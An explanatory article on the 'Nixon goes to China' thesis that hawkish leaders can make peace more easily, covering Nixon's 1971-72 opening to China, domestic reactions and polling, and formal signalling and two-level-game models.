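# The "Nixon goes to China" thesis: whether hawkish leaders are better placed to make peace

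## What the thesis claims and where it came from

The "Nixon goes to China" thesis is that a leader with a reputation for hostility towards a rival country can make peace with it more easily than a leader with a reputation for compromise. It is named after the American president Richard Nixon, who flew to Beijing in February 1972 to meet Mao Zedong, whose communist government the United States had refused to recognise since 1949. Economists and political scientists have since built formal models of the idea and run experiments on it, and commentators apply it to almost any politician who surprises his own side.

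Nixon was an unlikely president to make the trip. He had risen in politics by pursuing Alger Hiss, a State Department official whom he accused of spying for the Soviet Union, and as late as 1966 he was warning that "appeasement" of China in Vietnam would lead to a third world war. In *Another Nixon*, a satirical Harvard Crimson column from the time of the visit, Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat whom Nixon had beaten in 1968, is the president visiting Beijing, and a defeated Nixon complains about it on television from his home in California. This Nixon has little objection to the policy, but he minds that Humphrey went all the way to a communist capital, sat through a revolutionary opera, and probably had his own re-election in mind. The real Nixon had just made the same journey and sat through the same sort of opera. Why should the same trip look like statesmanship when one president makes it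 and like surrender when another does?

In *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025), Goldfien defines a hawk as a leader who favours coercion or confrontation in foreign policy, and a dove as one who favours cooperation and compromise. A leader's type is what he really prefers. Nobody else can observe it directly, so voters and foreign governments guess at it from his party, speeches and record. He acts against type when he does the opposite of what that reputation predicts. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz point out in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that if hawks regularly offered peace, the word "hawk" would stop meaning anything. The thesis can therefore only work if such offers stay fairly rare.

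Rapprochement means that two rivals establish better working relations, though the result may be no more than a cold peace. Domestic credibility is the degree to which a leader's own public believes him when he says that a deal serves the country. It differs from credibility with the rival, which is the degree to which the rival believes he will carry out his threats and promises.

### The history of the phrase

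The earliest known version of the argument comes from Nixon himself. In April 1971 China hosted an American table-tennis team, the first public sign of a thaw. *Richard Nixon and Henry A. Kissinger on 15 April 1971*, University of Virginia Press' annotated transcript of a taped telephone call, dates the "only Nixon" notion to that month. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had just spoken to Newsweek journalists. Nixon hoped Kissinger had told them that "no Democrat could have done it", and that Nixon had been able to do it because "the hawks trust me". Kissinger assured him that he had. As far as anyone has traced it, then, the idea began as a flattering claim that Nixon wanted the press to hear. It could still be true, but its origin is a reason not to treat its popularity in 1971 as independent evidence.

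In the same call, Kissinger also argued that the Chinese would not have thought Nixon "worth dealing with" if he had set a deadline for leaving Vietnam.

In July Nixon announced on television that he would go. Time judged the following week that his anti-communist credentials left him "far less vulnerable" than a liberal Democrat would have been. The magazine also expected little trouble because angry conservatives had no practical outlet, since neither Ronald Reagan nor George Wallace could hope to challenge a president who seemed about to settle the war. Conservatives with nobody else to vote for might still loathe the trip as much as ever, whereas those who trusted Nixon would have changed their minds about it. The columnist Walter Lippmann preferred the explanation from trust. He said there was no outcry because the reversal came from "a certified anti-communist", a remark The Australian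 later quoted.

Most writers cite an interview with Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, in the 6 December 1971 issue of U.S. News & World Report, published more than two months before the trip. The University of Montana keeps the interview among his papers under the title "A Size-up of President Nixon". Mansfield said it took a Republican, "perhaps only a Nixon", to have "made this break and gotten away with it". The magazine's editors shortened this to a heading close to the modern slogan. Mansfield said he was repeating something he had heard. The White House had been pressing the point on reporters since April, so he may have heard Nixon's own line second- or third-hand.

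Mansfield's remark still carried weight because a Democrat who concedes that no Democrat could have done it is acting against type, as the thesis says a hawk does in making peace. But the Wilson Center's *No, Not Only Nixon Could Go to China* cites Mansfield's own career as evidence against him. He had recommended moving towards recognition of Beijing in 1968, won re-election in 1970 with more than 60 per cent of the vote, and received an invitation from the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, before Nixon did. On the Wilson Center's reading, he was remembering how Republicans had punished Harry Truman for the "loss" of China in 1949, and was giving generous credit to a president who had confided in him.

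People later began using the phrase for cases other than China. In a 1991 *Star Trek* film, Mr Spock calls it an old Vulcan proverb. Switzer (2012), who thinks the idea is a myth, says it now describes a leader doing something that would enrage his supporters if anyone without his credentials tried it. He cites Benjamin Disraeli as a precedent from a century earlier, because Disraeli's Conservatives, not the Liberals, gave the vote to the mass of Englishmen.

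### Five claims in one slogan

People who repeat the slogan may have any of these in mind:

1. Voters believe a hawk more readily than a dove when he tells them that a deal with the rival is safe.
2. A hawk gains politically by offering peace.
3. A hawk pays less than a dove to get the same agreement approved at home.
4. The rival would sooner negotiate with a hawk.
5. Hawks make peace more often than doves.

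"The hawks trust me" is a claim about what hawks believe, while "gotten away with it" is closer to a claim about how much political damage a leader suffers. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other, and testing them takes somewhat different methods.

The claim about belief starts from an information asymmetry. The leader knows more than the voters because he has intelligence reports and specialist advisers, while they rely on newspapers. Voters can't check whether the rival will keep its word, so they look at who is recommending the deal. The leader's recommendation is a signal, an act from which observers can learn something hidden. How much voters learn from it depends on how differently he would have acted if the hidden facts had been different.

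An example with invented numbers shows how voters update a belief on such evidence. Take 200 occasions on which a deal is available. On 100 of them the rival would honour it, on the other 100 the rival would cheat, and only the leader can tell which is which. A dove recommends all 100 of the safe deals and, because he wants peace so badly, 80 of the unsafe ones. A hawk dislikes deals in general, so he recommends 50 of the safe ones and 5 of the unsafe. When the dove says yes, the deal is safe in 100 cases out of 180, or 56 per cent, which is barely better than the even odds the voters started with. When the hawk says yes, it is safe in 50 cases out of 55, or 91 per cent. The voters need not like the hawk or share his views. They only need to know how seldom he says yes. (The same arithmetic makes the dove the better witness against a deal: all 20 of those he turns down are unsafe, while the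 hawk turns down 50 perfectly good ones.)

The median voter model is the usual tool for analysing the claim that hawks gain votes by offering peace. If voters are ranked from most dovish to most hawkish, whoever wins the voter in the middle and everyone on one side of that voter has a majority. The leader of a hawkish party who offers peace moves towards the middle and looks moderate. A dove who makes the same offer confirms middle voters' suspicion that he is too dovish, and may have more to gain from talking tough.

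Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, warns that simple median-voter reasoning can mislead, because a leader has already invested in a particular coalition and may break it up by moving to the centre. His example is the late-1970s dispute over the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon that Washington was considering deploying in West Germany. A Christian Democratic government in Bonn might have been able to ask for it, but asking was nearly impossible for the Social Democrats, who were in office. As a party of the left, they would have been acting against type, but their reputation did not help them.

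Kreps and colleagues give the most compact statement of the view that doves must concede more at home than hawks to make peace. Had Humphrey won in 1968, they write, he could have gone to China too, but "his ticket would have been more expensive". They mean the concessions that a dovish president makes to sceptical legislators, typically more military spending in areas that a treaty doesn't cover. They call these extra concessions the ratification premium. This claim is weaker than the slogan, since a dove who makes the concessions still gets his treaty. It is also easier to test, because such concessions show up in budgets.

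### Negotiating at home and abroad at once

Putnam's best-known idea, the two-level game, helps explain why a rival might care whether it faces a hawk or a dove. In this game, a national leader bargains with the foreign government (Level I) and deals with the people at home whose consent he needs (Level II). Putnam calls this consent ratification. The term covers a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, but also acceptance by an army, a trade union or the general public if they could block the deal.

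A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would win approval at home. A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap. Suppose the United States and a rival want to scrap 100 missiles between them. The rival's politicians insist that the United States scrap at least 40, and the Senate will accept up to 60. Any American share from 40 to 60 will pass in both countries. If the Senate will accept only 50, the range narrows to 40 to 50, which is better for the United States. If it will accept only 30, no deal is possible. A smaller win-set therefore helps a negotiator get better terms, unless it is so small that it rules out a deal. American officials used this tactic in the Panama Canal talks when they told Panama that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators.

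If voters and senators do believe a hawk more readily, his win-set is larger than a dove's, which benefits the rival in two ways. The hawk has less excuse for refusing concessions, and he is less likely to sign an agreement and then fail to deliver it. Putnam calls such a failure involuntary defection when the leader means to keep his promise but his own side won't let him, as distinct from ordinary cheating. Nixon had himself been let down this way when the Japanese prime minister Eisaku Sato promised him a deal on textiles and could not deliver it.

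Mao gave more than one reason for preferring the right, and only one fits this logic. According to Goldfien, he told Nixon that people on the right can do what people on the left only talk about, which is a claim about who can deliver. Earlier he had told the American journalist Edgar Snow, whose account appears in Time's *Why Nixon Is Relatively Good*, that he preferred men like Nixon to social democrats who professed one thing and did another in power. His complaint there was about sincerity. He also told Snow that Nixon was welcome simply because he was in office, a reason that would apply to any president.

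### Being able to make peace and wanting to

The hawk's greater credibility does not mean that hawks make peace more often. In the example of the 200 occasions, if voters insist on being at least two-thirds sure before they accept a deal, the hawk concludes all 55 of the deals he recommends and the dove concludes none. If voters accept anything better than even odds, the dove concludes 180 deals and the hawk still only 55. The hawk's advantage in credibility is the same in both cases, so which leader concludes more deals depends on how much proof voters demand. In both cases, the hawk also rejects 50 deals that the rival would have honoured.

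Goldfien argues that to make peace, a leader must be able to win support for it at home and willing to pursue it abroad. Hawks tend to meet only the first condition and doves only the second. The public trusts a hawk's peace offer because he is reluctant to make one. How much the ability to win support matters also depends on electoral accountability, the power of voters to remove a leader whose policy they reject. Without it, a dove has little need to convince them.

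In Putnam's account, the chief negotiator has a veto, so a deal that would pass easily at home still fails if the leader doesn't want it. His example is Woodrow Wilson in 1919. Perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, and Britain and France could have accepted those too. Wilson refused them, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

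Selection effects make it harder to test the thesis by counting historical cases. Leaders attempt only some of the deals open to them, and those are not a fair sample. A dove who expects to lose at home may never open talks, so his disadvantage leaves no failed treaty in the record. Putnam notes that the expectation of rejection alone can end a negotiation before anyone votes. The doves who do go ahead may be unusually secure. Goldfien cites research by James Kim suggesting that dovish leaders pursue diplomacy with rivals when they are comfortably ahead in the polls. Hawks also select, but on other grounds. In the invented example, the hawk is no better than the dove at building a lasting peace, but 91 per cent of his deals hold up, against 56 per cent of the dove's, because he turned down 145 of the 200 deals, including half of those that would have lasted. A historian who had only the signed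 treaties might wrongly conclude that hawks are better at making peace last.

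## Nixon and the opening to China

Nixon's trip gave the thesis its name, but it is a single case with nothing to compare it to, so it doesn't prove the thesis, though people often cite it as proof. Humphrey lost in 1968, so nobody knows what would have happened to a dove who tried the same thing three years later. The evidence about Nixon himself is unusually good, though. He taped his telephone calls, pollsters asked about China before and after he went, and the conservatives who were angriest with him ran a candidate against him, so the vote totals are also evidence.

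### A hawk with a short record on China

In *With Fear and Favor*, a history dissertation on how American policy towards China changed between 1954 and 1971, Crean (2017) argues that Nixon was fiercely anti-communist but never especially anti-Chinese. Nixon had made his name in the Hiss case, so he had no need to join the hunt for whoever had "lost" China. He also kept his distance from Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader whose government had fled to Taiwan in 1949. In the campaigns of 1954 and 1958, he brought up China mostly to make the Democrats look weak. On Crean's account, he therefore had very little to take back in 1971.

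Crean overstates this. In his televised debates with John Kennedy in 1960, Nixon insisted on holding Quemoy and Matsu, two small Nationalist islands just off the Chinese coast, and his 1966 warning about a third world war was about China. But Crean is right that Nixon was known for fighting communism in general, and most voters would have known nothing more specific about his views.

In "Asia After Viet Nam", published in Foreign Affairs in October 1967, Nixon wrote that the United States could not afford to leave China "forever outside the family of nations". He also opposed rushing to recognise Beijing or admit it to the United Nations, and wanted China to change its behaviour first. The article could be read as support for either an opening or the existing policy, and conservatives read it as support for the existing policy. In 1968, Crean reports, a Nixon campaign aide sent it to Marvin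 Liebman of the Committee of One Million, the main lobby against dealing with Beijing, as a guide to where the candidate stood. In August 1971, a month after Nixon announced his trip, U.S. News & World Report identified the article as an early signal of the opening.

### Secret diplomacy

On 1 February 1969, twelve days after taking office, Nixon told Kissinger to privately encourage talk that the administration was exploring rapprochement with China, but to keep it out of the newspapers. Four days later Kissinger ordered a formal review of China policy. The State Department's historians conclude from these documents that the original push came from Nixon. That summer Nixon eased the rules on travel to China and let American visitors buy up to $100 of Chinese goods. He also sent messages to Beijing through the presidents of Romania and Pakistan.

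In February 1970, at a meeting of American and Chinese diplomats in Warsaw, the Chinese said they were interested in higher-level talks. Then Nixon sent troops into Cambodia, and the Chinese called off the Warsaw talks. Here his toughness in Indochina set the diplomacy back by months, though it may also have impressed Beijing, as Kissinger liked to tell him. Zhou's encouraging reply through Pakistan came only at the end of the year.

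Nixon ended the trade embargo in June 1971, two months after the table-tennis team's visit. In July Kissinger slipped away from reporters in Pakistan and flew to Beijing. He told Nixon in a memorandum, *My Talks with Chou En-lai* (1971), that he had talked with Zhou for seventeen hours. On 15 July Nixon announced on television that he would go to China.

Nixon's conservative allies knew almost nothing of his approaches to Beijing. In February 1971 a White House aide passed on their worries about a major shift in policy, and Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, replied that there was "absolutely no cause for alarm". Crean thinks this was accurate when Haig wrote it, because the breakthrough came only in April, but Nixon had already been courting Beijing for two years. Nixon said that April that the hawks trusted him, but some of them did so because they expected him to leave the policy unchanged.

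James Thomson, who had worked on China policy under Kennedy and Johnson and was now at Harvard, published an article in October 1970 arguing that Nixon alone had the "credentials" to act boldly on China without fear of the consequences at home. He sent a copy to Kissinger, who thanked him and promised to show it to his staff. This was six months before Nixon's taped call about the hawks, and it makes Thomson the earliest known person to make the "only Nixon" argument, rather than Nixon himself, who stood to gain from it. Nixon may have got the argument from Thomson through Kissinger, though there is no record of that.

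### Taiwan's seat and the Shanghai Communiqué

Nixon's treatment of Taiwan was the hardest part of the opening to defend at home. The United States still recognised Chiang's government as the government of China, and in the autumn of 1971 it was proposing that the United Nations seat both Chinese governments. Kissinger chose to make his second trip to Beijing, this time publicly, in the days before the vote. He had already asked George Bush, the ambassador to the United Nations, "do we want to win it that badly?", and Bush had said that they did.

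On 25 October the General Assembly voted to seat Beijing and expel the Nationalists, by 76 votes to 35 with 17 abstentions, according to Dube, who compiled documents on the opening for the University of Southern California. Munn (1971), in *Red China gains U.N. position*, called it the United States' worst diplomatic defeat in the history of the United Nations. Two conservative senators, Peter Dominick and James Buckley, began planning to cut American funding for the organisation. The day after the vote Reagan, then governor of California, telephoned Nixon and urged him to have the United States stop voting there and stop accepting its votes as binding.

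Dominick, Buckley and Reagan were all punishing the United Nations. Reagan had asked Kissinger in August whether the administration had gone "soft on China", and Kissinger had assured him that the Nationalists would not be expelled. Walter Judd, a former congressman and a leader of the old China lobby, did blame the White House. He said that other countries had taken Kissinger's trip as a signal and voted accordingly, but he no longer had much influence. Reagan would probably have blamed the White House too if Humphrey had been president and had sent an adviser to Beijing that month.

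Nixon and Zhou ended the February 1972 visit with the Shanghai Communiqué, in which each government stated its own views and both listed points of agreement. The American side acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait regarded Taiwan as part of one China, and said it did not challenge this. It named the withdrawal of all American forces from the island as an ultimate objective. But Nixon didn't recognise Beijing, and he kept the embassy in Taipei and the defence treaty with Taiwan. He also didn't need a Senate vote, because a communiqué is not a treaty. The trip is therefore poor evidence about whether hawks find it easier to get agreements ratified.

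### The reaction at home

Most of the 1971 figures below come from *What Nixon's 1972 China Trip Says About US-China Relations Today* (Kafura 2022). Crean reports the October poll, Time reports the 1954 poll, and Gallup reports its own March 1972 poll.

| Date | Finding |
|---|---|
| 1954 | 79% against admitting China to the United Nations, 8% in favour |
| May 1971 | 70% want friendlier relations with China |
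| July 1971, after the announcement | About two-thirds call the planned visit a good thing |
| August 1971 | 59% want to recognise Beijing |
| October 1971 | 68% approve of the trip, 52% worry that Nixon could "get fooled and trapped" |
| March 1972, after the trip | 68% expect it to be very or fairly effective for world peace |

Americans had clearly changed their minds about China since the 1950s. In May 1971, two months before Nixon announced his trip, 70 per cent of them wanted better relations. Kafura concludes that the public already supported an opening to China when Nixon made it. Nixon may already have influenced the poll, since he had been easing restrictions for two years and the American table-tennis players had just come home from China. But he had not yet asked the public to accept anything as dramatic as a presidential visit.

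The October poll fits less well with the idea that voters trust a hawk to make a good deal. Since 68 percent and 52 percent add up to 120 percent, at least a fifth of respondents must have approved of the trip while also worrying that the Chinese would outwit Nixon. Confidence that a hard-liner would never agree to a bad bargain can't explain their approval. More respondents might have worried about Humphrey, but no pollster asked.

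Nixon's own popularity rose slightly. Gallup measured his approval at 49 per cent in January 1972, 53 per cent in February before he left, and 56 per cent when he returned. The three-point rise over the trip is within the polls' normal error, and even the full seven-point rise is modest for a week of almost continuous television coverage. The White House put more emphasis on its gains among young people, whose approval had apparently jumped from 46 to 57 per cent after the July announcement. Nixon's staff issued a press release about the increase, although the polling firm had warned that it had interviewed too few young people to be sure.

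Leading Democrats could hardly object, because they had been asking for the same thing. Senator Edward Kennedy, then the front-runner for the party's nomination, had made better relations with China a central theme in 1969 and had criticised Nixon for moving too slowly. He said nothing for days after the announcement. The White House pointed this out to newspaper columnists, and Kennedy issued a statement of support. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, told Kissinger, "I am jealous". A few dissented, including the diplomat Averell Harriman, who had wanted a new China policy in the 1960s but now worried about offending Moscow.

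Nixon made his offer when the opposition party already agreed with it, which would have protected him even if no hawk had trusted him. Humphrey could not have counted on the same support from the Republicans. In June 1968 Liebman was already predicting that China policy would become a partisan issue and that Nixon would be the candidate defending the old policy.

The revolt came from Nixon's own side. William F. Buckley, the founder of National Review and the senator's brother, gathered prominent conservatives at his house in New York. According to The American Conservative, the group, later known as the Manhattan Twelve, announced a "suspension of support" for the president and chose an Ohio congressman, John Ashbrook, to run against him. They had other complaints about Nixon's foreign policy, but Buckley told Kissinger that China was the catalyst. Ashbrook entered the race on 30 December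 1971. Kurlander notes that the White House had tried to head off the revolt earlier that month by vetoing a child-care bill in fierce terms, so the quarrel was also about domestic policy.

In the New Hampshire primary in March 1972, a week after he returned from China, Nixon won 67.6 per cent of the Republican vote and Ashbrook won 9.7 per cent, according to *1972 New Hampshire Republican presidential primary*. Pete McCloskey, who ran as an opponent of the Vietnam War, won twice as many votes as Ashbrook. *The Conscience of the Movement*, a sympathetic account from the Ashbrook Center, reports that Ashbrook stayed under 10 per cent in all three states where he campaigned seriously.

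Time had predicted in July 1971 that angry conservatives would do Nixon little harm because they had nobody else to vote for. By March 1972 they could vote for a little-known congressman who had entered the race late, but very few did. Because he was a weak challenger to a sitting president, we can't infer from his result how Reagan would have done. Reagan did not run, and in September he had warned the Young Americans for Freedom, a conservative youth group, against opposing the trip. The evangelist Billy Graham's circle told the White House that they supported it completely. Conservative writers mostly did not trust Nixon on China, but conservative politicians and voters mostly stayed with him. We can't tell from a primary result whether they trusted him or simply did not want to help a Democrat.

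### What Mao said about rightists

Mao's conversation with Nixon on 21 February 1972 is the usual evidence that the Chinese preferred to deal with a hawk, but later writers have misreported it. Goldfien, for example, writes that Mao told Nixon that the right can do what the left only talks about. In the full American record, reproduced in the USC U.S.-China Institute's *Mao Zedong meets Richard Nixon, February 21, 1972* (1972), Nixon says this to Mao.

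Mao joked that he "voted for" Nixon in 1968, and Nixon replied that he must have been choosing the lesser of two evils. Mao then said "I like rightists", mentioned the British prime minister Edward Heath and the West German Christian Democrats, and added that he was "comparatively happy when these people on the right come into power". He gave no reason, but Nixon offered one, saying that in America, "at least at this time", "those on the right can do what ...".

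Nixon himself put to Mao the theory that hawks can deliver what doves can't, but Mao did not take it up. Kissinger spoke next and offered a different reason, that people on the left were pro-Soviet and would not encourage a move towards China. Mao answered Kissinger with "Exactly that".

Mao also sounded willing to receive a Democrat. If the Democrats returned to office, he said, "we cannot avoid contacting them". He complained about every president from Truman to Johnson, and remarked that the Republicans probably hadn't thought things out during their eight years in power either. Being a Republican had not helped Eisenhower in Beijing. These remarks come from notes by Winston Lord, an American official, and some of them are obviously banter.

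### Moscow, Vietnam and a public that had moved

Historians usually attribute the opening to the quarrel between China and the Soviet Union, which turned into fighting on their border in March 1969. Few people dispute this explanation of China's motives. After his secret visit, Kissinger told Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, that the Chinese were "scared to death of the Russians or they wouldn't be doing this". An American memorandum in the Ford Library lists fear of a Russian invasion as a major Chinese motive.

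Crean doubts that the Soviet Union explains why the United States sought the opening. Nixon gave Kissinger his first instructions more than a month before the Sino-Soviet border fighting began, so the fighting can have affected only his timing. In Crean's view, Nixon worried that China would one day be rich and heavily armed. The timing rules out the border clashes as the original cause, but China and the Soviet Union had been quarrelling since about 1960, and Nixon could have had that in mind from the start. Whether Crean is right about Nixon hardly matters for the thesis, because if fear of the Soviet Union led Mao to negotiate, it would have done so whoever was president.

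The Vietnam War also gave Nixon reasons to go to China. The Richard Nixon Foundation's *The Opening of China* presents the trip partly as a way to end the war through diplomacy with a larger communist power. Nixon also wanted to draw attention away from the war. In the call of 15 April 1971, transcribed by University of Virginia Press, Kissinger reported a Newsweek correspondent's view that Vietnam had vanished from the front pages, and Nixon was delighted. A Democratic president with half a million troops in Vietnam would have had the same two reasons to go, and they would probably have been stronger.

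Crean's own explanation is that public opinion changed first. The change began with fear, as Americans were telling pollsters by the early 1960s that China was a greater threat to peace than the Soviet Union. Isolating China made sense as long as they expected its communist government to collapse. In 1963 Roger Hilsman, a State Department official, said in a speech that the government was there to stay, and the press reacted well. Senator William Fulbright held hearings in 1966 at which leading scholars called for a new policy. Over the decade, a growing number of Americans came to support trade, travel and a United Nations seat for China, reasoning that a powerful China would be more dangerous if it were isolated.

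Nixon made this argument in Kansas City nine days before the announcement, when he told a meeting of media executives that China would inevitably become an enormous economic power and that isolating it would endanger the whole world. This was a hawkish argument for a dovish policy, although Hilsman had made much of the same argument eight years earlier in a Democratic administration. Crean admits that no survey asked people both how much they feared China and whether they wanted better relations, so he can't show statistically that the people who feared China were the ones who changed their minds.

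### What earlier presidents feared

One reason no president had gone to Beijing earlier is that the public was not ready in the 1950s. The subject was so sensitive in 1954 that the Pentagon barred students at the military academies from debating contests on whether to recognise Beijing, and West Point forfeited a match against Rutgers. Eisenhower said he disagreed with the ban but left it in place. Kennedy and Johnson both remembered how Republicans had attacked Truman over China, and neither wanted to face the same attacks.

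In the late 1960s, politicians still feared that the public would reject a new China policy, although public opposition had weakened. In January 1969 a group of senators, congressmen and China experts met in California, and most of them agreed that the public would not accept a major change. Jacob Javits, a liberal Republican senator, correctly said in March that the people were well ahead of the government. Johnson had left office in January without approving even a small relaxation of the trade ban, which his cautious secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had recommended only two weeks before Nixon's inauguration.

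Nixon misjudged the public as well. Dube quotes him telling an aide on 14 April 1971, the day before he boasted about the hawks, that "People are against Communist China period." The Harris poll showing 70 per cent in favour of friendlier relations came a month later. Nixon went ahead even though he believed the country was against him, while Johnson, who believed much the same, did not. This gives the thesis some support, since a leader who thinks the hawks trust him can worry less about everybody else.

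The Democrats held back partly from fear of the voters, but also because most of Johnson's foreign policy officials had concluded that Mao needed the United States as an enemy and that nothing important could happen until he died. They were probably right for most of Johnson's presidency. Crean adds that if Nixon had won in 1960, he would in all likelihood have continued Eisenhower's policy, even though he already had the same credentials as a hawk.

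### Whether a Democrat could have gone

The White House behaved as though a Democrat could also make the opening to China. When Zhou Enlai's invitation to Mike Mansfield, a Democratic senator, arrived in April 1971, Kissinger advised Nixon to "hold him off". In Beijing that July, he asked Zhou not to receive any members of Congress until Nixon had visited. A visiting senator can't change American policy, but Kissinger plainly did not expect the Chinese to refuse a Democrat or voters to punish one for going.

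A President Humphrey would have dealt with the same frightened government in Beijing and a public that was growing more open to relations with China. But Nixon's old allies would have opposed him, and Reagan would have been free to lead them. Humphrey could probably have gone, but later or more cautiously, and he would probably have had to give up more to do it, as Kreps and colleagues suggest.

Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, took the next step on 15 December 1978, when he announced that the United States would recognise Beijing from 1 January 1979. This meant breaking off diplomatic relations with Taiwan and giving a year's notice to end the defence treaty, both of which Nixon had avoided. Carter told congressional leaders only hours beforehand, although the Senate had voted 94 to 0 that summer for an amendment calling on the president to consult it before changing the treaty.

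Congress was angry but left recognition of Beijing in place. It amended Carter's bill on unofficial ties with Taiwan to add promises about the island's security, including a commitment to supply defensive weapons. The resulting Taiwan Relations Act passed the House by 339 votes to 50 and the Senate by 85 to 4, and Carter signed it in April 1979. Senator Barry Goldwater sued to save the defence treaty with Taiwan, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case that December.

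Carter had the Shanghai Communiqué and seven years of contact to build on, so his success doesn't prove that a Democrat could have made the first trip. But recognition was the more painful concession, and two Republican presidents had left it to him. Nixon had told Zhou he would complete it in his second term, which Watergate cut short. Gerald Ford then put it off while Reagan was challenging him for the 1976 nomination.

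## Why voters may believe a hawk who recommends peace

Nixon's boast that the hawks trusted him depends on the general point that people learn more from a recommendation when it goes against the adviser's known preferences. The political scientist Randall Calvert worked out the logic for any decision maker who relies on imperfect advice in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985). He found that under some reasonable conditions a rational person should listen mainly to advisers who share his own leanings. Cognitive theories of decision making had assumed that people behave this way, but Calvert derived it from the assumption that they want the best outcome.

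A voter who distrusts a foreign rival should listen mainly to hawks. They usually tell her what she already thinks, but when one recommends a deal, she has good reason to reconsider. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies this reasoning to foreign policy, where a leader may learn of a plan's dangers only when an adviser who would normally favour it opposes it.

A leader can also use a reluctant adviser to persuade other people. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, analyse a policymaker who favours a project but needs the consent of a more sceptical parliament. Suppose the project's hidden benefit is equally likely to be any value from −10 to +10. An adviser biased 6 points against the project recommends it only if the benefit is at least 6, which happens 20 per cent of the time, so parliament can expect an average benefit of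 8 when he does. An adviser biased 6 points in favour recommends it 80 per cent of the time, and parliament can then expect an average benefit of only 2. A policymaker who only wants to inform herself should pick an adviser who shares her bias, but if parliament is sceptical enough, she should pick one whose bias is closer to parliament's. Goldfien notes that elected doves often have a similar incentive to bring hawks into their governments.

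However, *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) finds that an adviser who disagrees more with the decision maker has more reason to look for evidence but reveals less of what he learns. A hawk who discovers that peace would be safe may keep it to himself.

### How much voters should believe each leader

Suppose voters are warier than in the example of the 200 deals, and start out thinking there is only a 40 per cent chance that peace with a rival is safe, meaning that the rival would keep the agreement. The leader knows whether it is. A hawk proposes peace with probability 0.5 if it is safe and 0.05 if it isn't, and a dove with probability 0.95 and 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the voters' belief after a proposal is the probability of a safe proposal divided by the probability of any proposal:

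- Hawk: (0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.20 ÷ 0.23, or about 0.87.
- Dove: (0.4 × 0.95) ÷ (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.38 ÷ 0.74, or about 0.51.

The hawk is ten times as likely to propose peace when it is safe as when it isn't, while for the dove the ratio is only about 1.6. Proposing most safe deals doesn't make the dove less credible. If she still proposed 95 per cent of them but only 5 per cent of the unsafe ones, voters would put the probability that her deal was safe at 0.93, higher than for the hawk's. Voters distrust her because they suspect she tolerates unsafe deals, and they can't see the ones she has turned down. Kreps and colleagues make the same distinction in their model of treaty ratification, where moderate doves are credible and the problem arises only for presidents so dovish that they would make a treaty's cuts even if the rival were going to cheat.

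The hawk proposes peace only 23 per cent of the time, against 74 per cent for the dove, so the number of safe agreements each delivers again depends on how much proof voters demand. For every 100 opportunities, the results are:

| Belief voters require | Hawk's agreements | Dove's agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 51% | 20 safe, 3 unsafe | 38 safe, 36 unsafe |
| Between 51% and 87% | 20 safe, 3 unsafe | None |
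| Above 87% | None | None |

How sure voters should be before accepting an agreement depends on how much they would lose if it broke down compared with what they would gain if it held. If the loss would equal the gain, they should accept anything better than even odds. If the loss would be three times the gain, they should want to be 75 per cent sure, and then only the hawk can make peace. Once the loss reaches about seven times the gain, even the hawk's recommendation isn't enough.

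The dove may be the worse choice for undemanding voters even though she gets them nearly twice as many safe agreements. Suppose voters gain 10 points from a good agreement and lose 8 from a broken one. They then need to be only 44 per cent sure that an agreement is good, so they accept proposals from either leader. Over 100 opportunities, they gain 176 points from the hawk's agreements and 92 from the dove's. The dove is the better choice only if a broken agreement loses them less than about 5.5 points, and at that level they would accept peace without any leader's advice.

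### Cukierman and Tommasi's election

The example assumes how often each leader proposes peace. In *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, the economists Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) try to explain why politicians who want to stay in office would behave this way, and when voters would reward them for it. Their earlier working paper of the same title (1995) contains two models, one of an election and one of a referendum.

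An incumbent party and a challenger compete in an election with many voters. Policy is a point *x* on a line, where a higher *x* can represent a more hawkish foreign policy. Each voter's ideal policy is *c* + *γ*, where *c* is the voter's own taste and *γ* is the state of the world. A low *γ* means that giving up a piece of territory would bring a lot of peace, and a high *γ* means that it would bring little. When *γ* changes, everyone's ideal policy moves by the same amount, so hawks remain more hawkish than doves. A party's ideal policy is *c* + *ε* + *γ*, where *ε* reflects which of its factions is dominant. Parties also value holding office for its own sake.

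The incumbent observes *γ* and its own *ε*, then proposes a policy that it must carry out if it wins. Voters know the party's usual position and see the proposal, but can't tell whether an unusual proposal comes from a change in the world or a change in the party. The voter in the middle decides the election, and the incumbent isn't sure exactly where that voter stands. If the challenger wins, it learns *γ* and carries out the policy it prefers.

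In equilibrium, the incumbent shifts its proposal by half of any change in its ideal policy, because it is balancing the policy it wants against its chances of winning. Voters know this, and they estimate the state of the world as follows:

expected *γ* = 2*θ*(*x* − *B*), where *θ* = variance of *γ* ÷ (variance of *γ* + variance of *ε*)

*B* is the party's average proposal, so *x* − *B* measures how unusual the new proposal is. *θ* is the share of the variation in the party's ideal policy that comes from the world rather than from the party's internal politics. Multiplying by 2 reverses the incumbent's halving.

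For example, suppose the middle voter's taste is 0, the hawkish party's is 3 and the dovish party's is −3. The hawks are in office and usually propose 2, but this time they propose −2, which is four steps more dovish. If *θ* is one quarter, voters estimate *γ* at −2. The middle voter then wants −2, which the hawks are offering, and expects the doves to choose −5, so the hawks win. If *θ* is three quarters and, for simplicity, the other numbers stay the same, voters estimate *γ* at −6. The middle voter then wants −6 and expects the doves to choose −9. The hawks' proposal has persuaded the middle voter to want a policy so dovish that the doves win, because −9 is three steps from −6 and the hawks' −2 is four steps away.

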